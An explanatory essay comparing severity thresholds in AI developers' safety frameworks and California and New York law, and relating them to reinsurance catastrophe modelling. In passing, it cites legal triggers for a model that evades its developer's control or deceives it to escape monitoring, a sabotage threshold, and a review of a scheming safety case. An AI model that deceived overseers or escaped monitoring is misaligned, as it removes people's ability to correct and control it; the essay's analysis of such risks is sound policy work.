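# Setting severity thresholds for AI catastrophe using catastrophe modelling practice

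## What do severity thresholds and catastrophe models do?

A severity threshold is the size of harm, in deaths, injuries or money, at which an outcome counts as severe or catastrophic. Companies that build advanced AI set such thresholds in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to testing new AI models for dangerous abilities and to safeguarding or withholding any that have them. Legislators have also begun to write thresholds into law. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurance companies, have spent decades estimating how often disasters of this size happen. Their main tool is the catastrophe model, a simulation that uses possible events, what they could damage and how badly to estimate how likely losses of different sizes are.

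AI severity thresholds differ widely, even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the first financial threshold is at least 200 times the second. The first threshold for deaths is perhaps 40 times the second, but this comparison is rough because the first also counts grave injuries.

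OpenAI (2026) was open about the mismatch when it published the second document in May 2026. It explained that the document was meant to show compliance with new rules in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were nearing or reaching the most dangerous levels described in the framework. OpenAI was still classifying models under the existing version in September, as its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra shows.

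### Severity, capability and risk

Suppose an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon. Whoever writes the rules for that model has to set a severity threshold, which is the number of people an attack would have to kill or injure to count as the kind of event the rules exist to prevent. The threshold describes the outcome of an attack, so it would be the same if the attacker had used a textbook instead of the model.

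A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards because it could lead to harm above the severity threshold. OpenAI has two for biological and chemical risk, called High and Critical. A model reaches High when it gives real help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against what the same person could do with the tools of 2021. A model reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or when it can run the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human intervention. OpenAI must have security controls and protections against misuse in place before it releases a model at High. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6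 System Card* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company treated all three models in that family as High for biological and chemical risk.

Developers like capability thresholds because they can test whether a model has reached them. An evaluator can give a model laboratory problems and mark the answers, but nobody can run a trial attack. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the approach most often adopted in frontier safety frameworks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the danger depends not only on a model's abilities but also on how many people want to do harm, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

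A risk threshold accounts for all of that. It limits the probability of harm of a stated size, so it needs two numbers rather than the one a severity threshold needs. In the weapon example, it might require that releasing the model add no more than one in a thousand to the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people. Other industries have long used risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation rules, which limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

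OpenAI specifies the size of harm but not its probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the Preparedness Framework 0% on whether it expresses risk tolerance as a quantity of harm combined with a quantity of likelihood. In its newer document, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but the passage on which risks it will accept contains no figure.

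A good reason for the gap is that AI has caused few large accidents, so any estimate has to rely on modelling and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues think such estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model. They recommend that a company first set a risk threshold, then map the pathways from a model's abilities to harm, then find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company makes its day-to-day decisions by testing models against it.

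### What moves when the severity threshold moves

In that procedure the severity threshold sits at the top, and a change there carries through to everything underneath. Some invented numbers show how. Say that five groups a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and that one successful attack in fifty kills more than 1,000 people. For small probabilities, the risk that the model adds is roughly

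attempts per year × rise in each attempt's chance of success × share of successes that pass the severity threshold.

With the limit of one in a thousand from above, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most one percentage point, since 5 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.001. If the severity threshold is lowered to 50 deaths, and one in five successful attacks is that deadly, the permitted rise falls to a tenth of a percentage point. A model that adds half a percentage point is therefore acceptable under the first threshold but needs safeguards under the second.

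OpenAI's own thresholds do not work this way. The top two biological tiers it lists under the lower severity bar repeat, almost word for word, the High and Critical definitions it used under the higher one. OpenAI probably did not calculate these definitions from either bar, but instead asked what sort of help from a model would be alarming and wrote that down. That is reasonable when no one trusts the probabilities, but it means the tier definitions are connected rather loosely to the severity bar.

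The severity threshold more visibly affects which dangers a company examines. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the resulting risk passes five tests. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, evaluators must be able to measure the ability, the harm must reach the severity threshold, people must not already be able to cause it with existing tools, and the damage must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025, saying that the framework covers only risks meeting its specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. The second document, which sets a lower threshold, has a separate category for "harmful manipulation", covering influence operations and election interference. The lower threshold may not be the reason for including it, since OpenAI wrote that document to satisfy outside rules and had to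 cover the risks they cover.

High severity alone is also not enough for OpenAI to track a risk closely. It judges nuclear risks likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but it moved both out of the group it tracks closely, largely because no one can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

### Why reinsurers need a number

An insurer collects a small premium from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. This works well for house fires, because one fire has almost no bearing on whether another happens, so total losses change little from year to year. But a hurricane can damage a hundred thousand houses in an afternoon, and the insurer then owes all of those customers at once. Insurers call this build-up of losses from a single cause accumulation, and it is the main reason they buy insurance of their own.

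Reinsurance covers part of an insurer's own losses. A typical contract might cover $400 million of an insurer's hurricane losses above the first $100 million. If a storm costs the insurer $250 million, the insurer bears $100 million and the reinsurer pays $150 million. If the storm costs $700 million, the reinsurer pays the full $400 million and the insurer bears the remaining $300 million. The loss at which the reinsurer starts paying, here $100 million, is called the attachment point. Governments sometimes provide a similar guarantee that starts paying above some very large loss.

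An attachment point resembles a severity threshold, since both mark a level of harm beyond which somebody has to act. But an insurer and a reinsurer negotiate an attachment point, each knowing roughly what it can afford to lose and what the cover costs. The result determines how the two companies split a loss and doesn't reflect how bad the event is for anyone else.

The reinsurer has to set its price before the hurricane season begins. Its own claims history is little help for a storm of this size, because the contract may go decades without a payout. Suppose the chance of a full $400 million payout is one in 200 each year, and the chance of a smaller one is negligible. The expected cost is then $2 million a year, and a reinsurer that charges less will lose money in the long run. If the true chance is one in 50, the expected cost is $8 million. The reinsurer also needs enough capital to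 pay if the storm comes. European rules require insurers to hold enough to survive a loss that has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any year.

A reinsurer that sells this cover for $1 million a year is betting that the chance is below one in 400, even if nobody there has estimated it. AI developers are in a similar position but are subject to less discipline. Koessler and colleagues observe that a company that releases a model necessarily accepts some level of risk. The company can do so without writing that level down.

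Reinsurers get their numbers largely from catastrophe models. The user of such a model supplies a list of insured property or people, with locations, values and contract terms. The model already contains a large catalogue of possible events, each with a yearly rate, and a set of relationships between the force of an event and the damage it does. It produces a distribution of losses, which gives the average loss per year and the yearly probability that losses will exceed any given amount. The second output is more relevant to an AI severity threshold because it provides a probability for any threshold, whether $1 billion or $200 billion.

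A catastrophe model's estimate of severity depends on which losses it counts. Economic loss is the total financial damage from an event, and insured loss is the part that insurers pay. If a flood does $10 billion of damage in a region where few people have flood insurance, insured loss might be only $1 billion, so insurers' records would show a tenth of the damage. AI severity thresholds mostly refer to damage regardless of who bears it, which makes them closer to economic loss, but insurers know insured loss best. Many catastrophe models also cover only property damage and leave out deaths, and a disaster can kill thousands of poor people while causing little insured loss.

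### From fifty deaths to millions

The harms at issue range from about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage to millions of deaths. The low end is comparable to a bad industrial accident or an ordinary hurricane. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that Britain's National Risk Register uses "catastrophic" only for events with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. The high end is the Critical level in biology, which OpenAI describes in terms of millions of deaths.

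Definitions of a global catastrophe set the highest severity thresholds, but they differ. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, introducing their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, said that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would qualify and that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not, and left the range between undecided. An event with 5,000 deaths would meet OpenAI's higher threshold but fall well short of theirs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population (about 800 million people today) over a wide area and humanity can eventually recover. The word "affects" is ambiguous. One of the paper's examples, the 1918 influenza pandemic, killed 50 to 100 million people, somewhere between 3% and 6% of those then alive, so it meets the 10% threshold only if people who fell ill are counted along with those who died.

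Everything in this range is a sub-extinction catastrophe, an event with very large losses that humanity survives. The range excludes extinction because insurance methods can't price it, not because it is unlikely or unimportant. Insurance moves money after a loss from people who still have it to people who need it, and extinction would leave no one in either group. No loss record could include a case of it. On many views, most of the loss would be the lives of people who would otherwise have been born later, and they own no property and hold no policies. In practice, pricing fails at losses far short of extinction, because a $10 trillion loss is many times the capital of the world's reinsurers combined.

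A severity threshold sets a minimum level of harm but no maximum, so an attack that kills 3,000 people and one that causes human extinction both meet it. Loss methods can help estimate how probability falls between the threshold and the largest survivable disasters, but they can't help with the step from those disasters to extinction.

### Finding the line or reading it

People currently set severity thresholds mostly by judgement and by looking at what others have chosen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, acknowledges that developers share no standard quantitative definition of these thresholds. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) leaves its own threshold unspecified and says that, apart from the clear cases, what counts as severe is for society to decide.

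*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers examined a DeepMind safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They found no definition of severe harm, so they consulted a New York law and a British government scale and settled on more than $1 billion in economic impact, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The reviewers may have had no better option in the time available, but officials had set those figures for other purposes.

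Catastrophe modelling might improve on borrowing a severity threshold in two ways. The modest way is to take a threshold that somebody else has set and work out what it implies, such as how often disasters have crossed it, how much rarer the next size up is, and how far to trust these estimates. The ambitious way is to find the threshold itself, as the point on the scale of losses where the evidence shows that severe harm begins. Koessler and colleagues give a reason to doubt the ambitious version. They argue that deciding how much risk is acceptable means weighing harms against benefits, settling how much the cost of precautions should count, and choosing how cautious to be when the estimates are poor, and that regulators have the best standing to make these value judgements. However, their argument concerns risk thresholds, and a severity threshold is only one half of a risk threshold.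 It is still open whether that half can come from loss data, or whether we can only use the data to work out what we have committed ourselves to by choosing it.

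## Where do AI developers and laws draw the line for a catastrophe?

California and New York set their severity threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI uses nearly the same figures in the document it wrote to comply with California's law, and much higher ones in its own policy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind give no general figure. The table compares OpenAI's two documents with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and three laws: California's SB 53 (available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the EU AI Act.

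| Document | Date | Deaths or injuries | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not required |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | July 2026 | No figure; one weapons threshold refers to COVID-19 | No figure | Not required |
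| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | April 2026 | No figure | No figure | Not required |
| California, SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | In effect from January 2027 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |
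| European Union, AI Act | 2024 | No figure | No figure | Not required |

The European law regulates "systemic risk", and developers can show they comply by following a Code of Practice. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to cover both the European and Californian terms, so it applies the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion to its European obligations too. OpenAI says systemic risk includes harms above those figures, so smaller harms could also count.

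Other developers organise their policies similarly. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve policies, including Meta's, Microsoft's and xAI's. One common element is a set of capability thresholds, the levels at which particular abilities would pose severe risk. Such a threshold commits a company to more or less depending on what the company means by "severe".

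### From 100 people to 50

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's bill, *SB 53* (2025), described a "catastrophic risk" as one in which a model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". When the committee considered the bill again in September, the threshold for deaths or serious injuries was 50 people.

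The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists thirteen ways legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The list omits the change from 100 to 50, perhaps because it broadened the bill.

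Legislators may have accepted a lower figure in exchange for tighter wording. In July the harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September it had to come from a single incident. This is a guess, because the committee does not describe any such trade.

Given the bill's history, one might expect a better explanation of its severity figures. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, saying that regulation should draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then convened a working group, which used research, historical case studies and modelling to recommend a policy. The committee's summaries connect the group's work to transparency, capability thresholds and outside audits, but not to the severity figures.

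New York made the same change, from 100 people to 50. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The amended act repeats California's definition almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the act also adopts California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, so New York probably took the figure of 50 from California instead of deriving its own.

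California's law requires a yearly review of some definitions, but not of "catastrophic risk". By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature would have to adopt any update, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The July bill gave the Attorney General power to change who counted as a large developer, but not what counted as a catastrophe.

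New York's review is wider. From 2028, an office in the Department of Financial Services must report every year and may recommend changes to any part of the act. Neither state's definition adjusts the $1 billion for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, the threshold will fall by half in real terms in about 23 years, even if the laws stay the same.

### What the wording covers

The legal threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together, although people often shorten it to "50 deaths", as the committee does in its own synopsis. A chemical attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would pass it. The same attack would fall short of the figure in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which counts only deaths. That is odd in a document meant to show compliance with the California law, although OpenAI's open-ended definition could still cover the attack.

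The money thresholds differ in a similar way. Both laws count damage to or loss of property, whether tangible or intangible, but exclude falls in the value of shares. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts economic damage, a broader category. If a cyberattack stopped card payments across a country for a week, businesses might lose $5 billion in income, while repairs and stolen money came to $300 million. The economic damage would be more than $5 billion, but the property damage could be as little as $300 million, depending on whether a court treats lost income as lost property. Estimates of how often disasters pass the legal threshold will therefore tend to be too high if they are based on records of total economic damage.

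The single-incident rule matters most for harm that builds up slowly. If an AI agent stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people over a year, the total would be $2 billion. The July wording would probably have covered this as one scheme. Under the final wording, a developer could argue that it was 200,000 separate incidents. Insurers and reinsurers have the same argument about what counts as one event, because an attachment point often applies to the losses from a single event. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no single-incident rule, although its requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy would rule out some slow losses.

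Both laws also restrict how the harm happens. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude some very large disasters. If a fault in a model that set drug doses for a hospital network killed 200 patients, the deaths would probably not count. A $5 billion cyberattack would probably not count either if human hackers directed every step and used a model as an assistant. The July bill would have covered that attack, because it included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The narrower wording may well have removed more cyberattacks from the definition than the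 lower figure added.

Both laws cover harm to which a model would "materially contribute", even if it is not the only cause, but neither defines the phrase. The exclusions help a little. They remove lawful activity by the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, and risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data).

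Developers usually ask how much a model adds to what people could do anyway, but they use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. When DeepMind decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other companies have released. If a competitor's public model offers the same dangerous help with weaker safeguards, DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little. The California exclusion does not cover information that people can get only from other foundation models, so a developer could find a release acceptable under its own policy and still have a catastrophic risk to disclose under the law.

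Some of the dangers that worry developers most cannot be measured by counting deaths. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", though the sabotage itself might hurt nobody. DeepMind has thresholds for models that speed up or automate AI research, partly because such models could make every other AI risk harder to manage. An insurer would describe these as changes in the hazard, like the removal of a flood barrier, and would measure them by the yearly probability of a loss, not its size.

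Both laws attach their figures to a "foreseeable and material risk". Their thresholds therefore cover both severity and likelihood, but they put a number only on severity. A developer has to decide for itself whether a one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths is material.

### Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19

Anthropic at first used figures to illustrate catastrophic risk but later dropped them. Version 1.0 of its policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, the scale OpenAI still uses. By May 2025, version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarized the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of "catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning". Anthropic gives existential threats and the fundamental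 destabilization of global systems as examples.

The new examples describe far worse outcomes than the old figures. An attack that killed 5,000 people would have matched the 2023 description, but it would not threaten human survival and probably would not destabilize global systems. Anthropic is probably not applying the examples strictly, because one of its capability thresholds covers known chemical weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", even though a chemical attack by a small group seems very unlikely to destabilize the world.

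Anthropic handles the legal figures in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published for SB 53. In a June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, but its suggested wording replaces the numbers with "significant death, injury, or damage". The company thus supports a lower threshold for the law than it uses in its own policy.

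Version 3.4 contains one concrete measure of severity, in its threshold for novel weapons, which covers weapons that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The threshold applies to models that could stand in for the rare experts such a weapons project would otherwise need. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which could use the model to do work that normally requires one of the world's few hundred top specialists. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026, explaining that it wanted to more closely match the threat it was concerned about (Anthropic, 2026).

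A reference event has some advantages over a number. COVID-19 killed millions of people, made many more ill, closed schools and shrank economies. Comparing a weapon with COVID-19 takes account of all these effects without anyone having to decide how many dollars equal a death. A reference event is also easier to picture than a figure. A biologist can ask whether a new pathogen might spread as widely as the coronavirus did, without having to defend an estimate of 4 million deaths against one of 6 million.

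The main disadvantage is that the size of the event is uncertain. Countries have reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO estimates about 15 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, for 2020 and 2021 alone. "Comparable" is vague too. The threshold is 7.5 million deaths if it means within a factor of two of WHO's estimate, but if it means within a factor of ten of the reported count, the threshold is 700,000, which is still 14,000 times California's figure.

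The pandemic's toll also depended on how people responded. Vaccines arrived within a year, and the same virus might have killed many more people in 1990. Anthropic's comparison doesn't specify whether to judge a weapon's "consequences" against the defences of 2020, those of today, or none. A catastrophe model can estimate the yearly probability of more than a million deaths, but a modeller must choose a numerical threshold before estimating the yearly probability of "another COVID-19".

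OpenAI does something similar for its Critical level in biology, which refers to new agents comparable to those in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous category. This describes the weapon rather than the outcome, so a laboratory scientist can apply it more easily. But it leaves the number of deaths even more open, because a release of such an agent could infect a single office or start an epidemic.

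### Severe harm without a definition

Google DeepMind sets its thresholds using the words "severe" and "significant" but defines neither. A model reaches a Critical Capability Level when, without safeguards, it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, still listed as the latest in July 2026, added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is "significant but not severe". The glossary explains both tiers but not how significant harm differs from severe harm.

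DeepMind must add a safety case to its risk assessment before releasing a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, but the risk assessment alone is enough at the lower tier. Staff who think a model could help with an attack that kills 300 people have to decide which requirement applies, and the framework gives no death toll for comparison.

DeepMind's weapons threshold has another ambiguity. It applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale", which could mean that the attack must be severe or that the expected harm must be. If a model adds one percentage point to the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, the attack is severe by almost any standard, but the added expected harm, in the statistical sense, is 100 deaths.

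The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the lower tier but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case on scheming had to improvise a definition of catastrophe, which included more than 100 deaths and was based partly on a New York law. If that law was the RAISE Act in its original form, the legislature has since halved the figure. Reviewers who started from the amended act, or from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, would have tested the safety case against a different standard.

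### High and low thresholds

None of these figures appears to have a published derivation. OpenAI cites no loss data, catastrophe model or evidence of what the public regards as catastrophic for its thresholds, and the legal definitions come with no calculation. The numbers look like conventions because they are round, and because California and New York halved the number of people without changing the $1 billion, which doubled the amount of money the definition implicitly equates with each person.

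OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms. Anthropic likewise wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, rather than expand to cover every legal obligation. This concern is sensible because a company has a limited number of specialists, and treating every billion-dollar fraud as a catastrophe might leave fewer of them to work on the risk of pandemic weapons. But the same reasoning would support a threshold of $50 billion or $500 billion as well as it supports the figure OpenAI chose.

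How high a threshold should be also depends on what happens when a risk passes it. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and sets no particular standard for how well they must do so. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can require the company to withhold a model or stop developing it. A threshold of 50 deaths burdens a developer far less if passing it leads to a report than if it leads to a halt. This could justify OpenAI's two sets of figures, although its top biological tiers hardly differ between the two documents.

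The laws set a much lower threshold for reporting accidents than for planning. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured, it must tell the state within 15 days in California and generally within 72 hours in New York. Even when nobody is hurt, it must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July version of SB 53 would have required a report whenever someone gained unauthorized access to a foundation model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The final law requires one only if the access leads to death or injury.

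The best argument for a lower threshold in company policies is that nobody can predict the size of a disaster accurately. A developer might leave a certain kind of attack out of its framework because it expects the attack to kill 500 people, and the attack might then kill 5,000. A threshold well below the harm the company most wants to prevent leaves a margin for such mistakes. It also gives the company more evidence to use, because smaller disasters are more common and may show how a larger one could happen. DeepMind has partly done this by adding its lower tier, which has lighter requirements.

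A low threshold also has drawbacks. The committee reports that critics of AI regulation think the evidence is too limited to justify it and fear that early safeguards will slow innovation. A lower threshold would bring more models under those safeguards. The number of models added depends partly on how much more likely a disaster with 50 deaths is than one with several thousand. If the smaller disaster is only twice as likely, lowering the threshold changes little, but if it is a hundred times as likely, lowering the threshold changes a company's policy substantially.

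## How does a catastrophe model produce a loss estimate?

Insurers learned from Hurricane Andrew that they had badly misjudged the chance of a very large disaster. The storm crossed southern Florida in August 1992 and cost them $15.5 billion, more than three times as much as any earlier hurricane. *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) reports that many weather experts had thought the worst possible American hurricane would cost insurers less than $10 billion. Karen Clark, who founded the modelling firm Applied Insurance Research (AIR) five years before Andrew, later told Business Insurance that people had put the worst case at about $7 billion. The first hurricane model produced losses as high as $60 billion, but even the companies that used it did not believe the figures.

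Within hours of Andrew's landfall, AIR estimated that the storm could cost insurers $13 billion. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, recall that most of the industry was sceptical. The storm bankrupted several insurers, although the counts differ. Lecomte and Gahagan name nine that failed as a direct result, eight of them Florida companies with less than $5 million each to spare. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) cites official sources for at least 11 failures and an industry body for at least 16 during 1992 and 1993. The failed companies left more than $400 million in unpaid claims. Florida's guaranty fund covered these by charging the surviving insurers, and the charge bankrupted a tenth company by Lecomte and Gahagan's count.

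Insurers had once tracked accumulation by sticking pins in maps to mark the buildings they covered, so that they didn't insure too many that a single fire could destroy. Churney and Ma explain that this practice had largely died out by the 1960s and 1970s, because it was slow and there had been few major losses. Many companies estimated future losses from their own past claims instead. Meanwhile people kept building on the coast, and the value of insured coastal property in Florida rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993.

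Six years before Hurricane Andrew, *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (Clark, 1986) explained why past claims are a poor guide to future losses. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake caused $364 million of losses, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. But some researchers thought the same earthquake in 1985 could do more than $30 billion of damage, because there was so much more property in the area. Adjusting for inflation therefore missed most of the increase. An early actuarial paper, *Insurance and the Natural Hazards*, suggested estimating what past disasters would cost if they struck today's buildings. Clark thought even this gave only a rough answer because there were so few past disasters to work with, and her solution was to simulate thousands of hypothetical storms.

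### From a storm to a bill

In a catastrophe model, a hurricane that comes ashore near a large city on the Gulf coast starts as one entry in the event set, the model's catalogue of possible disasters.

Clark built her event set from records of American hurricanes between 1900 and 1985. For each simulated year, her program drew the number of hurricanes from a distribution fitted to those 86 years, then drew a landfall point for each storm. Some stretches of coast had no recorded hurricane, so Clark averaged the counts over neighbouring stretches rather than assume that no storm could strike there. Next the program drew each storm's central pressure, forward speed and direction, and the distance from its centre to the strongest winds. From these it calculated the wind speed in each zip code the storm affected.

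The program drew these values from fitted curves, so it could create a hurricane stronger than any on record. Clark left it to meteorologists to decide which storms were too strong to be possible, and acknowledged that they set the limits somewhat subjectively.

The second part of the model is the exposure data, which describe the property in the storm's path. The insurer supplies the location, value and construction type of each building. Suppose one zip code contains 1,000 insured houses worth $400,000 each, or $400 million in total, and the wind there reaches 130 miles per hour. Just after Andrew, companies could only say how much property they insured in each county, but by 2017 most American insurers could give the coordinates of each building. Errors are still common. The Insurance Journal article, written by someone who works in catastrophe analytics, reports out-of-date values, placeholder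 figures and buildings listed under the wrong construction type.

The third part, the vulnerability function, turns wind speed into a damage ratio, which is the cost of repairs divided by the value of the building. If the ratio for these houses is 25% at 130 miles per hour, the damage comes to $100 million. Engineers derive these functions from published research, laboratory tests, surveys of damaged buildings and insurance claims, according to *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe* by Verisk, one of the largest modelling firms. A vulnerability function can give the wrong ratio if the buildings were not built the way the model assumes. After Hurricane Andrew, investigators found that many builders had not followed the building code, which made the damage worse.

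The financial module calculates how much of the loss each party pays. Suppose each owner pays the first $20,000 of damage. If each of 1,000 houses has $100,000 of damage, the insurer pays $80,000 per house, or $80 million. If half the houses have $200,000 of damage and the rest have none, the insurer pays $180,000 on each of 500 houses, or $90 million. The economic loss is $100 million in both cases, but the insured loss is higher in the second because fewer owners pay the first $20,000. A modeller therefore needs to know how damage varies from house to house as well as its average.

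The module also applies limits on payouts and any reinsurance. Many models add an allowance for demand surge, the rise in repair costs when thousands of people need builders and timber at the same time. The program then adds up the losses in every zip code to get a total for the storm.

AI severity thresholds are defined by deaths as well as dollars, and Verisk says its models can also estimate injuries and fatalities. To estimate deaths, a modeller could keep the same event set but would need to know how many people were in each building and how likely a given level of damage was to kill them.

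### What an event loss table reveals

Modellers repeat these steps for every event in the catalogue to produce an event loss table, which lists each simulated event with its yearly rate and estimated loss. A real table can have tens of thousands of rows, but the invented example below has five, including the Gulf hurricane that costs $50 billion.

| Loss from the event | Yearly rate | Rate × loss | Rate of a loss at least this large | Yearly probability | Return period |
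|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.10 | $0.10 billion | 0.1525 | 14.1% | 7.1 years |
| $5 billion | 0.04 | $0.20 billion | 0.0525 | 5.1% | 19.6 years |
| $50 billion | 0.01 | $0.50 billion | 0.0125 | 1.24% | 80.5 years |
| $200 billion | 0.002 | $0.40 billion | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 400.5 years |
| $1,000 billion | 0.0005 | $0.50 billion | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 2,000.5 years |

The third column adds up to an average annual loss (the expected loss per year over all modelled events) of $1.7 billion. The two rarest events account for $0.9 billion of it, or 53%, even though one or the other happens only about once in 400 years. Averaging past claims therefore works badly, because a century of records has a 78% chance of containing neither event. An insurer using a record with neither event would typically estimate the average annual loss at about $0.8 billion, less than half the true figure.

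The fourth column adds up the rates from the bottom of the table. Losses of at least $50 billion have a rate of 0.01 + 0.002 + 0.0005 = 0.0125 a year. Modellers usually assume that events arrive independently at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance of no such event in a year is then exp(−rate), so the chance of at least one is

yearly probability = 1 − exp(−rate).

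For a rate of 0.0125 this gives a probability of 1.24%. The correction makes little difference for rare events but matters for common ones. At a rate of two events a year, for example, the probability is 86%, not 200%.

The return period is one divided by the yearly probability. People often misread it as a fixed gap between disasters. In this table, losses of at least $50 billion recur about every 80 years on average, but there is a 37% chance that a given 80-year period has none. Kneuer (2005), in *Using Cat Simulation Models After the Loss*, told fellow actuaries that a return period has no easy interpretation as a probability and advised them not to look for one.

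An exceedance curve plots the yearly probability of a loss of at least a given size. In the invented table, a loss of at least $1 billion is 57 times as likely in a given year as one of at least $200 billion, so lowering a severity threshold from $200 billion to $1 billion would include many more events. The ratio would differ for another hazard.

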